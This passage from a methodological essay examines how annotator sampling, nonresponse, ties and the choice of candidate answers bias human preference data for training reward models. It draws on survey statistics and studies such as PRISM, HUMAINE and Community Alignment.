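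An effective sample size of 400 gives a margin of under 5 points on one overall share, which many newspapers would accept in a poll. Having few people is most harmful to estimates for subgroups. A random sample of 40 would contain about 8 devout annotators, but could easily contain 4 or 12. If ρ is 0.1 among the devout, 2,000 judgements from those 8 people would carry as much information as 77 independent ones, and the margin on their 90% preference for the religious reply would be nearly ±7 points. In a sample of 1,000 people with 10 judgements each, about 200 would be devout, and the margin would be ±1.8 points.

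For a group that makes up 2% of the population, the same 1,000 annotators would include about 20 members, and the margin on an even split would be close to ±10 points. Reducing it to ±3 would take about 10,000 annotators. The developer could instead deliberately recruit more people from the group and give their answers less weight afterwards, which would make the overall figures somewhat less accurate. The first premise therefore holds for the population as a whole and for its larger groups, given random selection and around a thousand people, but it holds for small minorities only if the developer deliberately recruits them.

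### More items or more judgements per item

A developer who has settled on 1,000 annotators with 10 judgements each still has to decide whether to have 10,000 items judged once each, 1,000 items judged 10 times each, or something in between.

For training a reward model, labelling new items is usually more useful than labelling the same items again. In the error bound of Zhu and colleagues, both increase n, but only a new item can introduce a new kind of difference between answers. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports this with data from outside preference learning. The task was to predict how a panel of annotators would label an item after seeing only some of the panel's labels. Spreading a fixed budget over all the items beat concentrating it on fewer of them at all 15 budget settings, significantly so at 14. In three collections of labelled dialogue, a second extra label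 on the same item reduced the prediction error by only about a third as much as the first.

Studies of evaluation data suggest the opposite. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier work on five datasets. In that work, adding judgements per item improved the reliability of model comparisons more than adding items did. A budget of 1,000 judgements or fewer, with more than 10 per item, was enough to capture the spread of human responses. But the work treated each item as if it had been judged by a new set of people, which amounts to assuming that ρ is zero.

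Their newer study drops this assumption. It simulates a test between two models, one that matches human judgements and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, to find the fewest judgements needed to show a significant difference. When the simulation tracked annotators across batches of social media comments, comparing the models' accuracy against the majority label required 2,500 judgements instead of 500. For a set of 350 conversations that each of 123 people had judged for safety, the same comparison required 5,000. With 20% of responses altered instead of 30%, even 50,000 judgements on those conversations were not enough.

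The best number of judgements per item depended on the measure. For the comments, one judgement per item was most efficient for measuring accuracy against the majority label, while 20 were best for measuring how far a model's distribution of labels was from the human one. For the safety conversations, the best numbers were 40 for accuracy and 100 for distribution. Pandita and colleagues studied safety and toxicity labels rather than choices between answers, so their exact numbers may not carry over. But the general pattern makes sense, because estimating a full distribution takes more judgements than finding the majority label. A developer who wants to know how people are divided on particular items has to ask many people about each one.

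Three judgements per item, the usual number, are a poor compromise for this purpose. Tripling them to nine reduces the chance of a wrong majority on the bereavement item only from 22% to 10%, and estimating the share of people who hold the majority view to within 9 percentage points takes 100 people. In the ratings that Broukhim and colleagues collected on prompts chosen to be innocuous, three or four people per answer gave moderate reliability and nine came close to good reliability.

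To save money, Broukhim and colleagues suggest having AI models rate the answers first. People agreed more with each other when the models gave the answers sharply different ratings, so they propose buying two human ratings for those items and three for the rest. This is risky for questions of value, though it might work for ordinary questions of quality. In the short-story study, an automated judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98% of pairs, while the human vote was 55% to 45%. A developer who relied on the judge's confidence would have bought fewer human ratings for those pairs, even though readers were divided.

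Repeated judgements on the same item are worth collecting when the developer needs to know how opinion divides on that item, wants to tell carelessness from real disagreement, or is building a test set for choosing between models, and also when good items are expensive to write. Most training data meets none of these conditions, so a mixed design seems best. Each of the 1,000 annotators could judge eight items that nobody else sees and two from a shared set of 20. The developer would then have 8,000 different items for training and 100 judgements on each of the 20 shared items, enough to estimate the split on each to within about 9 percentage points.

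## People who cannot be asked and people who do not answer

The second premise is that annotators differ from the rest of the target population only by chance, or in ways that the developer can correct. The calculations of how many annotators a developer needs relied on this premise because they were based on random selection. In practice, the developer cannot reach some people, and many of those it does reach decline to take part. Either group may hold different views from the people in the dataset.

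### How missing people shift an estimate

When a sampling frame leaves people out, the error depends on how many it leaves out and how different they are, as *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* explains. For a share or an average:

coverage bias = share left out × (average among those covered − average among those left out)

In the version of the bereavement case where 20% of the population is devout, 10% of the devout prefer the secular reply, compared with 85% of everyone else. If the frame includes no devout people, the estimate is 85% instead of 70%, a bias of 0.20 × (85 − 10) = 15 percentage points.

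Some gaps in coverage do little harm. About 90% of Americans have internet access, according to *Undercoverage and nonresponse in web surveys*. If a web survey misses the other 10%, their answers have to differ from everyone else's by 50 points to move the result by 5. Pew Research Center (2015) compared its full sample with its web respondents alone on 406 questions. The results differed by 5 points or more on only nine questions, and by 0 or 1 point on more than two-thirds of them. Internet access is therefore a fairly minor worry in a rich country, and if the target population is chatbot users, people who are offline don't belong to it anyway.

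People inside the frame can still be missing because they don't respond. Each person has some probability of responding, called the response propensity, and trouble starts when it is related to their opinion. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, describe an approximation by the statistician Jelke Bethlehem:

nonresponse bias ≈ covariance of response propensity and opinion / mean response propensity

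Suppose the developer invites a random sample of the population to judge the bereavement item, and 5% of those who prefer the secular reply respond, compared with 4% of those who prefer the religious one. Counting a secular preference as 1 and a religious one as 0, the mean response propensity is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.047, and the covariance between preference and propensity is 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.047 = 0.0021. The bias is 0.0021 / 0.047, or about 4.5 points. If the developer sends 100,000 invitations, 3,500 people who prefer the secular reply and 1,200 who prefer the religious one respond, so the secular share is 74.5% among respondents, compared with 70% in the population.

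The effective sample size can take this bias into account. An estimate's mean squared error is its variance plus its squared bias. A simple random sample of n people has no bias, so its mean squared error is 0.21/n. With unlimited responses from the developer's pool, the variance disappears but the squared bias, 0.0447², remains. The two errors are equal when n is about 105, so an estimate from this pool can't be more accurate than one from a random sample of about 105 people, however many responses the developer collects.

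| Responses, one per person | Stated margin of error | Effective sample size, counting bias | Chance that the stated range includes the true 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points | 54 | 82% |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | 96 | 11% |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | 104 | under 0.1% |

Going from 1,000 responses to 10,000 improves the estimate only as much as adding eight random respondents would. But the stated margin of error shrinks by two-thirds, so the developer becomes confident in a wrong answer. With only 100 responses, the margin is usually wide enough to include the true value.

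A higher response rate doesn't necessarily help. If 50% and 40% responded instead of 5% and 4%, the estimate would still be 74.5%, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. If the developer offered more money and this raised the rates to 10% and 6%, overall response would almost double, but the estimate would move further from the truth, to 79.5%. The US National Academies warn that extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may increase bias in some estimates. Developers can't easily tell whether this has happened. Flygare and Hedlin point out that nonresponse makes the covariance hard to estimate, since nobody knows the opinions of people who didn't answer.

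### Why more data cannot make up for selection

Meng reaches his division of error into data quality, data quantity and the difficulty of the problem through a short derivation. Let X be 1 for each person in the population who prefers the secular reply and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for each person whose judgement is in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the fraction of the population in the dataset, which is the average of R. The share of the dataset that prefers the secular reply is the average of R × X divided by f. Subtracting the true share gives

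error = average(RX) / f − average(X) = (average(RX) − f × average(X)) / f

The expression in the last brackets is the covariance of R and X, which equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. Since R is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

error = data defect correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation of X

The data defect correlation is the correlation between having a judgement in the dataset and holding a particular opinion. The identity is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are correct. Bethlehem's formula has the same structure but uses each person's probability of responding instead of whether they responded.

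If the developer invites the whole population and gets the 5% and 4% response rates, then f is 0.047, the middle term is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.458. A data defect correlation of only 0.022 is therefore enough to produce an error of 0.0447. Most researchers would consider a correlation that small negligible.

The identity also shows that the rule that a poll's accuracy doesn't depend on population size relies on random selection. In a simple random sample, the data defect correlation is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size, and this cancels the effect of N on the middle term. Without random selection, the correlation need not shrink as the population grows. If it stays fixed, the error grows with √N relative to that of a random sample of the same size, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. With 1,000 annotators and a population of 100 million, a correlation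 of 0.0003 is enough to cause the 4.5-point error, while random selection would typically keep the correlation to around 0.0001.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. He imagined pooling all the polls from the final weeks, which he roughly guessed might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. By comparing a large election survey with the actual results, he estimated a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for people who reported that they would vote for Donald Trump. In an evenly divided electorate, this could happen if 1.05% of other voters reported their intentions but only 0.95% of Trump's voters did. The 2.3 million reports would then be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. A pollster who ignored the bias would state a margin of error of 0.06 points instead of the appropriate 5 or so.

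A biased dataset can still be more accurate than a smaller, less biased one if it includes most of the population. Meng compares an administrative dataset covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey that has a 60% response rate. The administrative data are more accurate unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. But preference datasets include only a tiny fraction of the people they are supposed to represent, so their developers can't rely on coverage to make up for bias.

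### Three surveys of vaccination

To calculate the data defect correlation, a researcher needs the true answer from another source, because everyone in the dataset has R = 1. Such sources are rare, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses in the United States. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, checked three online surveys from the first half of 2021 against these counts.

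| Survey | Typical size | How it found people | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | An online panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

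In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size, after accounting for bias, was less than 10. The Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% range included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The CDC figure could be somewhat wrong, but even allowing for a 5% error in it, the Facebook survey was still 14 to 20 points too high.

The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because, even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree in its sample was nearly 20 points too low, and these people were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census survey did adjust for education and race, and its estimate in late May was still more than 10 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship may have contributed, because it is related both to vaccination and to whether people answer surveys. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither,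 although they made up only about 1% of the final sample. The Axios–Ipsos results needed little weighting, which suggests that careful recruitment contributed more to their accuracy than weighting did.

A reward model only needs data on which answers people prefer, but a biased sample can get comparisons wrong too. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of just 0.31 with the CDC's ranking, although the correlation rose to 0.78 by May.

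The sample of 1,000 people was more accurate than the sample of 250,000 because of how Ipsos selected them. A thousand Facebook users would have had the same bias as 250,000, plus more random error. The study is good evidence that a small preference dataset could represent a population better than a huge one, but it gives no evidence that a small dataset does so when its annotators are recruited for convenience.

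### Who is missing from preference data

Annotation projects usually recruit from crowdwork platforms, where people do paid tasks online, and then narrow the pool further. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), 428 people on the platform Prolific compared pairs of interfaces generated by a language model. All were native English speakers in the United States with jobs, degrees and regular experience of chatbots. Each had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks, with an approval rate above 90%. Only 2.3% were 65 or older, an age group that makes up more than a fifth of American adults. These filters are sensible ways to find competent annotators, but each one excludes people who might have different preferences.

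An even narrower pool, a small group of PhD students, annotated the preference data for *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media. Its developers argue that detailed criteria for each comparison limited the effect of cultural and individual differences. That is a fair defence if the annotators' job is to apply a stated criterion, the role Coyne calls extension, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what the public thinks.

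Outsiders can't make this kind of assessment for most commercial chatbots. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

Nonresponse also affects individual items. Suppose a developer has a perfect random sample of annotators and lets them skip items that upset them. On the bereavement item, 70% prefer the secular reply, and 10% of them skip it. Of those who prefer the religious reply, 40% skip it, perhaps because more of them have recently sat with a dying relative. The estimated share preferring the secular reply will then be 0.63 / 0.81, or 78%. Although 81% of annotators answer the item, the bias is larger than in the example where fewer than 5% of people responded.

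Forcing everyone to choose creates a different problem, because some people will answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of research on such answers. In a classic 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave to the same questions at another time. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. A developer who wants both honest abstentions and a complete sample should record who abstained on which item, to at least check whether abstentions are concentrated in particular groups.

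Ties are a milder form of abstention, and developers often drop them because a simple choice between two answers cannot record them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States each talked to two chatbots at once and then compared them. In the overall verdict, people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, compared with 12.5% for people aged 55 and over, so dropping ties would remove a slightly larger share of older people's judgements. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, either because the chatbots were similar or because most conversations gave people no reason to notice a difference.

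Dropping that many ties can make indifference look like a preference. Suppose 65% of annotators see no difference in safety between two answers, 20% prefer answer A and 15% prefer answer B. Without the ties, A wins 57% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.29. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) instead counts a neutral response as half a vote for each option. Here, that would give A 52.5% and reduce the gap to 0.10.

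Attention checks remove people who have already agreed to take part. Some are fairly safe. In HUMAINE, an AI model checked for single-word messages and pasted text, and people who received three warnings had to leave, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a riskier check for ordinary users who compare answers from two models. It infers how attentive each user is from how often they favour the more powerful model. Careless users will choose more or less at random, but a careful user who likes the weaker model's warmer tone or its willingness to talk about prayer may favour the more powerful model just as rarely. If the developer drops both, the remaining users will favour the more powerful model more often, as the check assumes attentive users do.

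Developers are unlikely to notice any of these biases during normal testing. They usually evaluate a reward model on comparisons held back from training, which come from the same annotators or the same pool. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such an evaluation can't detect a distortion that affects the whole pool. A reward model trained on a pool that is 85% secular would predict the choices of other people from that pool very well. No independent figure like the CDC's count exists for how people want a model to answer the bereaved, so the developer has nothing else to check the model against unless it pays for a better sample.

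### PRISM and the choice of who decides

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of how annotator selection affects other people. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, the researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and their values, then held up to about six conversations with chatbots, some on any topic and others on something controversial or important to them. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

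Kirk and colleagues tried harder than most to recruit a varied group for PRISM. For the UK and the US, they used samples of about 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remained. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate. The sample still has large gaps. Everyone had to speak English, 65% of participants were white, and only 60 of the 1,500 came under Asia in the regional breakdown. More than half had no religious affiliation, and 31 were Muslim. Another limitation is that 104 participants completed the survey but held no conversations. PRISM would be a poor guide to world opinion on a question like the bereavement item, despite covering 75 countries.

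In their welfare experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when some people choose a chatbot that everyone has to use. They repeatedly drew a group of participants from the US sample and picked the model with the highest average rating in that group. They then examined the distribution of that model's ratings in the whole US sample and, separately, among people who were not male, people who were not white, and people under 45. They drew the group in seven ways. Four took 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample, and three took 100 people who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over.

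The smaller the representative group choosing a model, the more likely it was to pick one that the population liked less. This is ordinary sampling error, and everyone is exposed to it. The US sample as a whole did worse when 100 men chose than when 100 representative people did. Its chance of reaching any given level of satisfaction was no higher and sometimes lower.

When 100 white people chose, the US sample appeared to do better on average than when a representative group of 100 did, but people who were not white did worse. This is likely because white people made up most of the sample and so had the most influence on its average. A group drawn only from them would identify white people's favourite more reliably than a mixed group of the same size. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that excluding minorities improved the product.

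Kirk and colleagues found that sampling from a single group tends to make people outside it worse off. In the scheme with people aged 45 and over, younger people are outside the group, although the researchers' examples of the pattern are sex and ethnicity. They found similar results in the UK sample and when they measured how often people chose a model rather than how highly people rated it. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's first choice when it was among the models answering their opening message, so better sampling would not have produced a model that most people preferred.

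The experiment has important limits. Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on any group's feedback, though they say that would have been the ideal test. Instead, the groups chose among 21 existing models, and with so few options a biased group will sometimes pick the same model as a representative group. People also chose their own topics, so a group might favour a model because of what its members talked about rather than what they valued. The samples were too small to be representative on characteristics that the researchers didn't measure. The models include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old, and the researchers instructed all of them to answer in 50 words or fewer. The rankings no longer matter, but there is no obvious reason why a narrow group's choices would suit everyone else if the models were newer.

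### Later tests of who the annotators are

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven language models on feedback from separate groups. The feedback came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to prompts about gender. For each comparison, such as women's ratings against men's, both groups contributed the same number of ratings.

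The differences were small but consistent across the seven models. Training on women's feedback instead of men's reduced toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white people's feedback instead of Black people's raised it by 4.6 points. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points, so the difference between using women's and men's feedback was about a seventh of that reduction. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot, which helps explain why changing the group did not change the models more.

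Ali and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score their models' toxicity and emotional awareness, and did not measure people's satisfaction. They therefore showed that the source of the feedback changes a model's behaviour, but not that each group would be happier with the model trained on its own feedback. PRISM measured satisfaction but did not train any models. A convincing test would have to train models on each group's feedback and measure how satisfied each group is with the resulting models.

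HUMAINE, a newer study, compared how 28 models ranked among different groups. Petrova and colleagues, who ran it, work for Prolific and recruited participants through it. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of these differences may be noise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and first among older people in both countries. A developer who asked only younger people might have chosen a different model, but probably not a disastrous one.

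Evidence also suggests that a sample's composition sometimes matters little. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions* collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people on which of two actions was better in a described situation. The rate at which they chose actions expressing a given trait was consistent across all recorded demographic groups. This is a reason not to assume that every demographic difference produces a difference in preferences, although groups with the same average rate can still disagree about particular situations.

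These studies suggest that selection does modest harm on many ordinary questions and much more on questions that divide the people who take part from those who don't. Religion is a likely example, but the studies that trained models or ranked chatbots by group did not test it. PRISM, HUMAINE and the study by Ali and colleagues all relied on people who had signed up to Prolific, so even some of the most careful projects do not meet the first half of the second premise, that annotators differ from everyone else only by chance. The second half depends on whether weighting can correct the differences, and the Census survey's failure on vaccination shows that adjusting for education and race may not be enough.

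A developer who doesn't want to rely on weighting could spend part of the budget on a few hundred annotators recruited from random addresses, as Ipsos did. If they all responded, 300 people would estimate the secular share to within about 5 points, with a smaller typical error than any number of judgements from the pool with 5% and 4% response rates. The developer could also check the rest of its data against their answers. But some of them wouldn't respond, and even the Axios–Ipsos panel was 4.2 points off by mid-May.

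## Which prompts and answers people are shown

The third premise is that the items cover the matters on which the population disagrees. If they don't, better recruitment can't make up for it. Even in a perfect random sample, devout annotators shown two secular replies to the grieving woman will pick the one they dislike less, and the dataset will record that choice but not that they wanted a prayer.

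### Items are a sample too

A developer usually wants to know how people would judge every prompt of a certain kind, such as all requests for comfort, and the items in the dataset are only a sample of these. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied data in which both people and items vary, such as customers' ratings of films. He writes each judgement as an overall average plus an effect of the person, an effect of the item and a residual. The three are independent, so their variances add, and averaging divides each one by the number of people, items or judgements. If everyone makes the same number of judgements and every item gets the same number:

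variance of the average = person variance / people + item variance / items + residual variance / judgements

Suppose that 70% of choices across all requests for comfort favour the secular reply, which gives a single judgement a variance of 0.21. Suppose also that differences between people account for 10% of that variance, differences between prompts for another 10%, and the residual for the rest. The share of choices favouring the secular reply on a given prompt would then typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points, perhaps because some users mention a church and others don't.

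| People | Judgements each | Items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | ±6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | ±6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 200 | ±2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | ±1.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±3.0 points |

With 20 items, recruiting ten times as many annotators narrows the margin of error by a tenth of a point, and asking the entire population would barely narrow it further. The estimate is better when 100 people judge 10,000 different items between them than when 10,000 people all judge the same 20.

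Popular items make the problem worse, as prolific annotators do. In Owen's main example, a Netflix dataset of over 100 million ratings, a few films received so many ratings that the item term is about as large as it would be with 1,800 equally popular films.

Analysts who leave variation between items out of their model become more overconfident as they add people. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found this problem in brain imaging, where researchers show people a few faces or words and draw conclusions about faces or words in general. In simulations with moderate variation between items, accounting for that variation reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 people and 64 items, but by 67% with 64 people and 16 items.

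Having too few annotators can be just as limiting as having too few items. *Two Emojis of Difference* had three annotators, too few to produce a reliable ranking with any number of items. With 27 annotators, the existing items would have been enough.

The formula also assumes that the items are a random sample of everything the developer cares about. But there is no list of all possible answers to a prompt to sample from, and a language model usually writes the candidates. If that model never offers a prayer, the developer can't learn how people rate prayers from its answers, whether there are 20 items or 10,000.

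### What models offer and what people choose

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, measured how much the candidate answers leave out. Its example is much like the bereavement item, with one group of users wanting spiritual comfort and another wanting a secular reply.

They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and a say in public decisions.

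The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four answers to each, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 model. One was the model's default answer. The researchers picked the other three so that one represented each end of a value dimension and one was balanced. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of these scores.

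People's scores varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If they are right, recruiting in more countries will add little to the range of values covered unless the prompts also include topics that divide people.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each. GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and they matched only 41% of human preference scores. This lean was somewhat weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

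The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The researchers excluded every choice of Llama's default answer, which participants picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. They did this because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two such options and only one of the opposite kind. But excluding it also discards evidence that many people were content with the sort of answer models normally give.

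An American participant saw about seven prompts on each dimension and picked the default on more than half, so each score often rests on about three choices. With so few choices, even people who chose at random would have scores scattered widely around the middle. The spread of scores therefore overstates how much people's values differ, and the 41% is best treated as a rough indication.

The judge is a smaller worry because it agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of the survey answers, depending on the language and dimension. Random mistakes would pull the models' scores towards the middle, so the judge's mistakes could have produced the pattern only if they consistently favoured one side.

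Developers typically show annotators up to four answers that a model has generated independently. Averaged across models, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. This is the most important finding for preference data, and it doesn't depend on the human scores. In the 85% of sets without a traditional answer, a person who wanted one could not have expressed that preference, however the developer had recruited her.

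Generating more answers in the same way is an inefficient way to get a traditional one. If 15% of sets of four include a traditional answer, and every answer has the same chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%. A developer would need 23 answers to have a 60% chance of getting at least one. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't reliably help either, since it varied the wording more than the values.

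### Asking for answers that differ in values

Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. In one example, a user who is procrastinating asks to chat. When GPT-4o wrote four answers independently, it cheerfully agreed every time and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one defended taking a break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested starting with five minutes of work. With this method, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

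The researchers tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and gathered candidate answers in three ways. GPT-4o then acted as an annotator who always picks the answer closest to a given value. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices with four methods, and GPT-4o compared the trained models with the originals. The table gives the share of comparisons that the larger Llama model won after training with direct preference optimization (DPO). A figure near 50% means that training hardly moved the model towards the value.

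| Value the judge favoured | Llama, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | Llama, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the third premise. The simulated annotator always chose traditional answers, as if everyone in the sample were devout, and the model still learned almost nothing from independent answers. Using 21 models instead of one barely helped. Across all values, methods and model sizes, negatively correlated answers from Llama beat PRISM's original answers in 31 of 32 cases. Independent answers from Llama alone generally did no better than PRISM's, even though PRISM's 50-word limit may have left its models less room to express values.

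GPT-4o both made the choices and marked the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's version of traditional values, which may differ from a devout person's. Zhang and colleagues consider their negative result, that ordinary candidates fail even on two very broad dimensions, stronger than their positive one. They would have liked to show that the method works for many other kinds of preference.

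Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four answers. After a second round of collection in autumn 2025, it had 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons were in languages other than English. The first set of answers in each conversation contained three negatively correlated answers and a default one. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on them. The annotators are less representative than the YouGov samples because all of them had to know some English, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

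*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that a single Llama model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, whereas PRISM drew on many models. What Llama generates as "diverse values" therefore limits which values can appear in Community Alignment. In a pilot study for the YouGov survey, about 200 people in each country could describe the answer they wanted if none of those on offer suited them. A developer could add the same option to a preference dataset and use the replies to find out what the candidate answers are missing.

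### When rare answers distort the picture

If a dataset simply counts first choices, adding a prayer to a set of secular replies can make the prayer win even though most people prefer a secular reply. With 70% of people preferring secular replies, three equally good ones split the vote and get about 23% each, so the prayer wins with 30%. Direct comparisons between two answers avoid this problem, because 70% choose the secular reply over the prayer however often the pair appears.

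A reward model has a related problem because it has to place all the answers on one scale. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data and no restrictions on its scores ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to another answer chosen at random. This happens because the training loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. An answer's rank therefore depends on which other answers the developer included.

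Suppose the candidates are the secular reply, a well-written prayer and two equally clumsy versions of that prayer. Everyone prefers the good prayer to the clumsy ones, but the 30% who want a prayer prefer even a clumsy one to the secular reply. The secular reply therefore wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the other three. The good prayer wins 30% of its comparisons with the secular reply and all of its comparisons with the clumsy prayers, for an average of 77%. If annotators compare all the pairs equally often, the reward model will score the good prayer higher than the secular reply and predict that 57% of people prefer it.

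Sampling answers independently, without deliberate variety, doesn't guarantee a neutral set of candidates. It tends to produce several versions of one popular answer, which can cause the same distortion in the other direction. If the candidates are a good secular reply, two clumsy versions of it and one prayer, the reward model will predict that 92% prefer the good secular reply to the prayer.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when a Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, its best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears. If it can reproduce them, the mix of answers doesn't affect the scores. People with opposing values usually produce preferences that the model can't reproduce exactly, so datasets designed to record disagreement are the most exposed to this distortion.

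*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the set. In a test on a single prompt, with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed an ordinary reward model considerably more than a weighted one. In the example with three prayers, giving each prayer a third of the weight of the secular reply makes the secular reply rank first again. The developer still has to decide what counts as a copy. A measure of text similarity might treat a Catholic prayer and an evangelical one as near-duplicates, though the people who want them would not.

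Rare answers can also mislead if they are badly written. Annotators may reject a stilted prayer because of its prose, and the dataset will record this as a preference for secular comfort. For the YouGov survey, researchers chose sets whose options seemed equally plausible, but nobody can check hundreds of thousands of sets by hand. A developer could have religious writers edit a sample of the prayers and see whether more people then choose them.

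### The prompts people bring

Varied answers reveal little if the prompts never touch on anything people disagree about. One way to get varied prompts is to recruit varied people and let them write their own, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM. They asked participants to divide their conversations equally between topics of their choice, their values and controversial subjects. Software that grouped the opening prompts by meaning sorted 70% into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned.

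For each topic, the researchers estimated how the chance of raising it varied with a person's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, after accounting for the type of conversation. Of these estimated differences between groups, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. For example, one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

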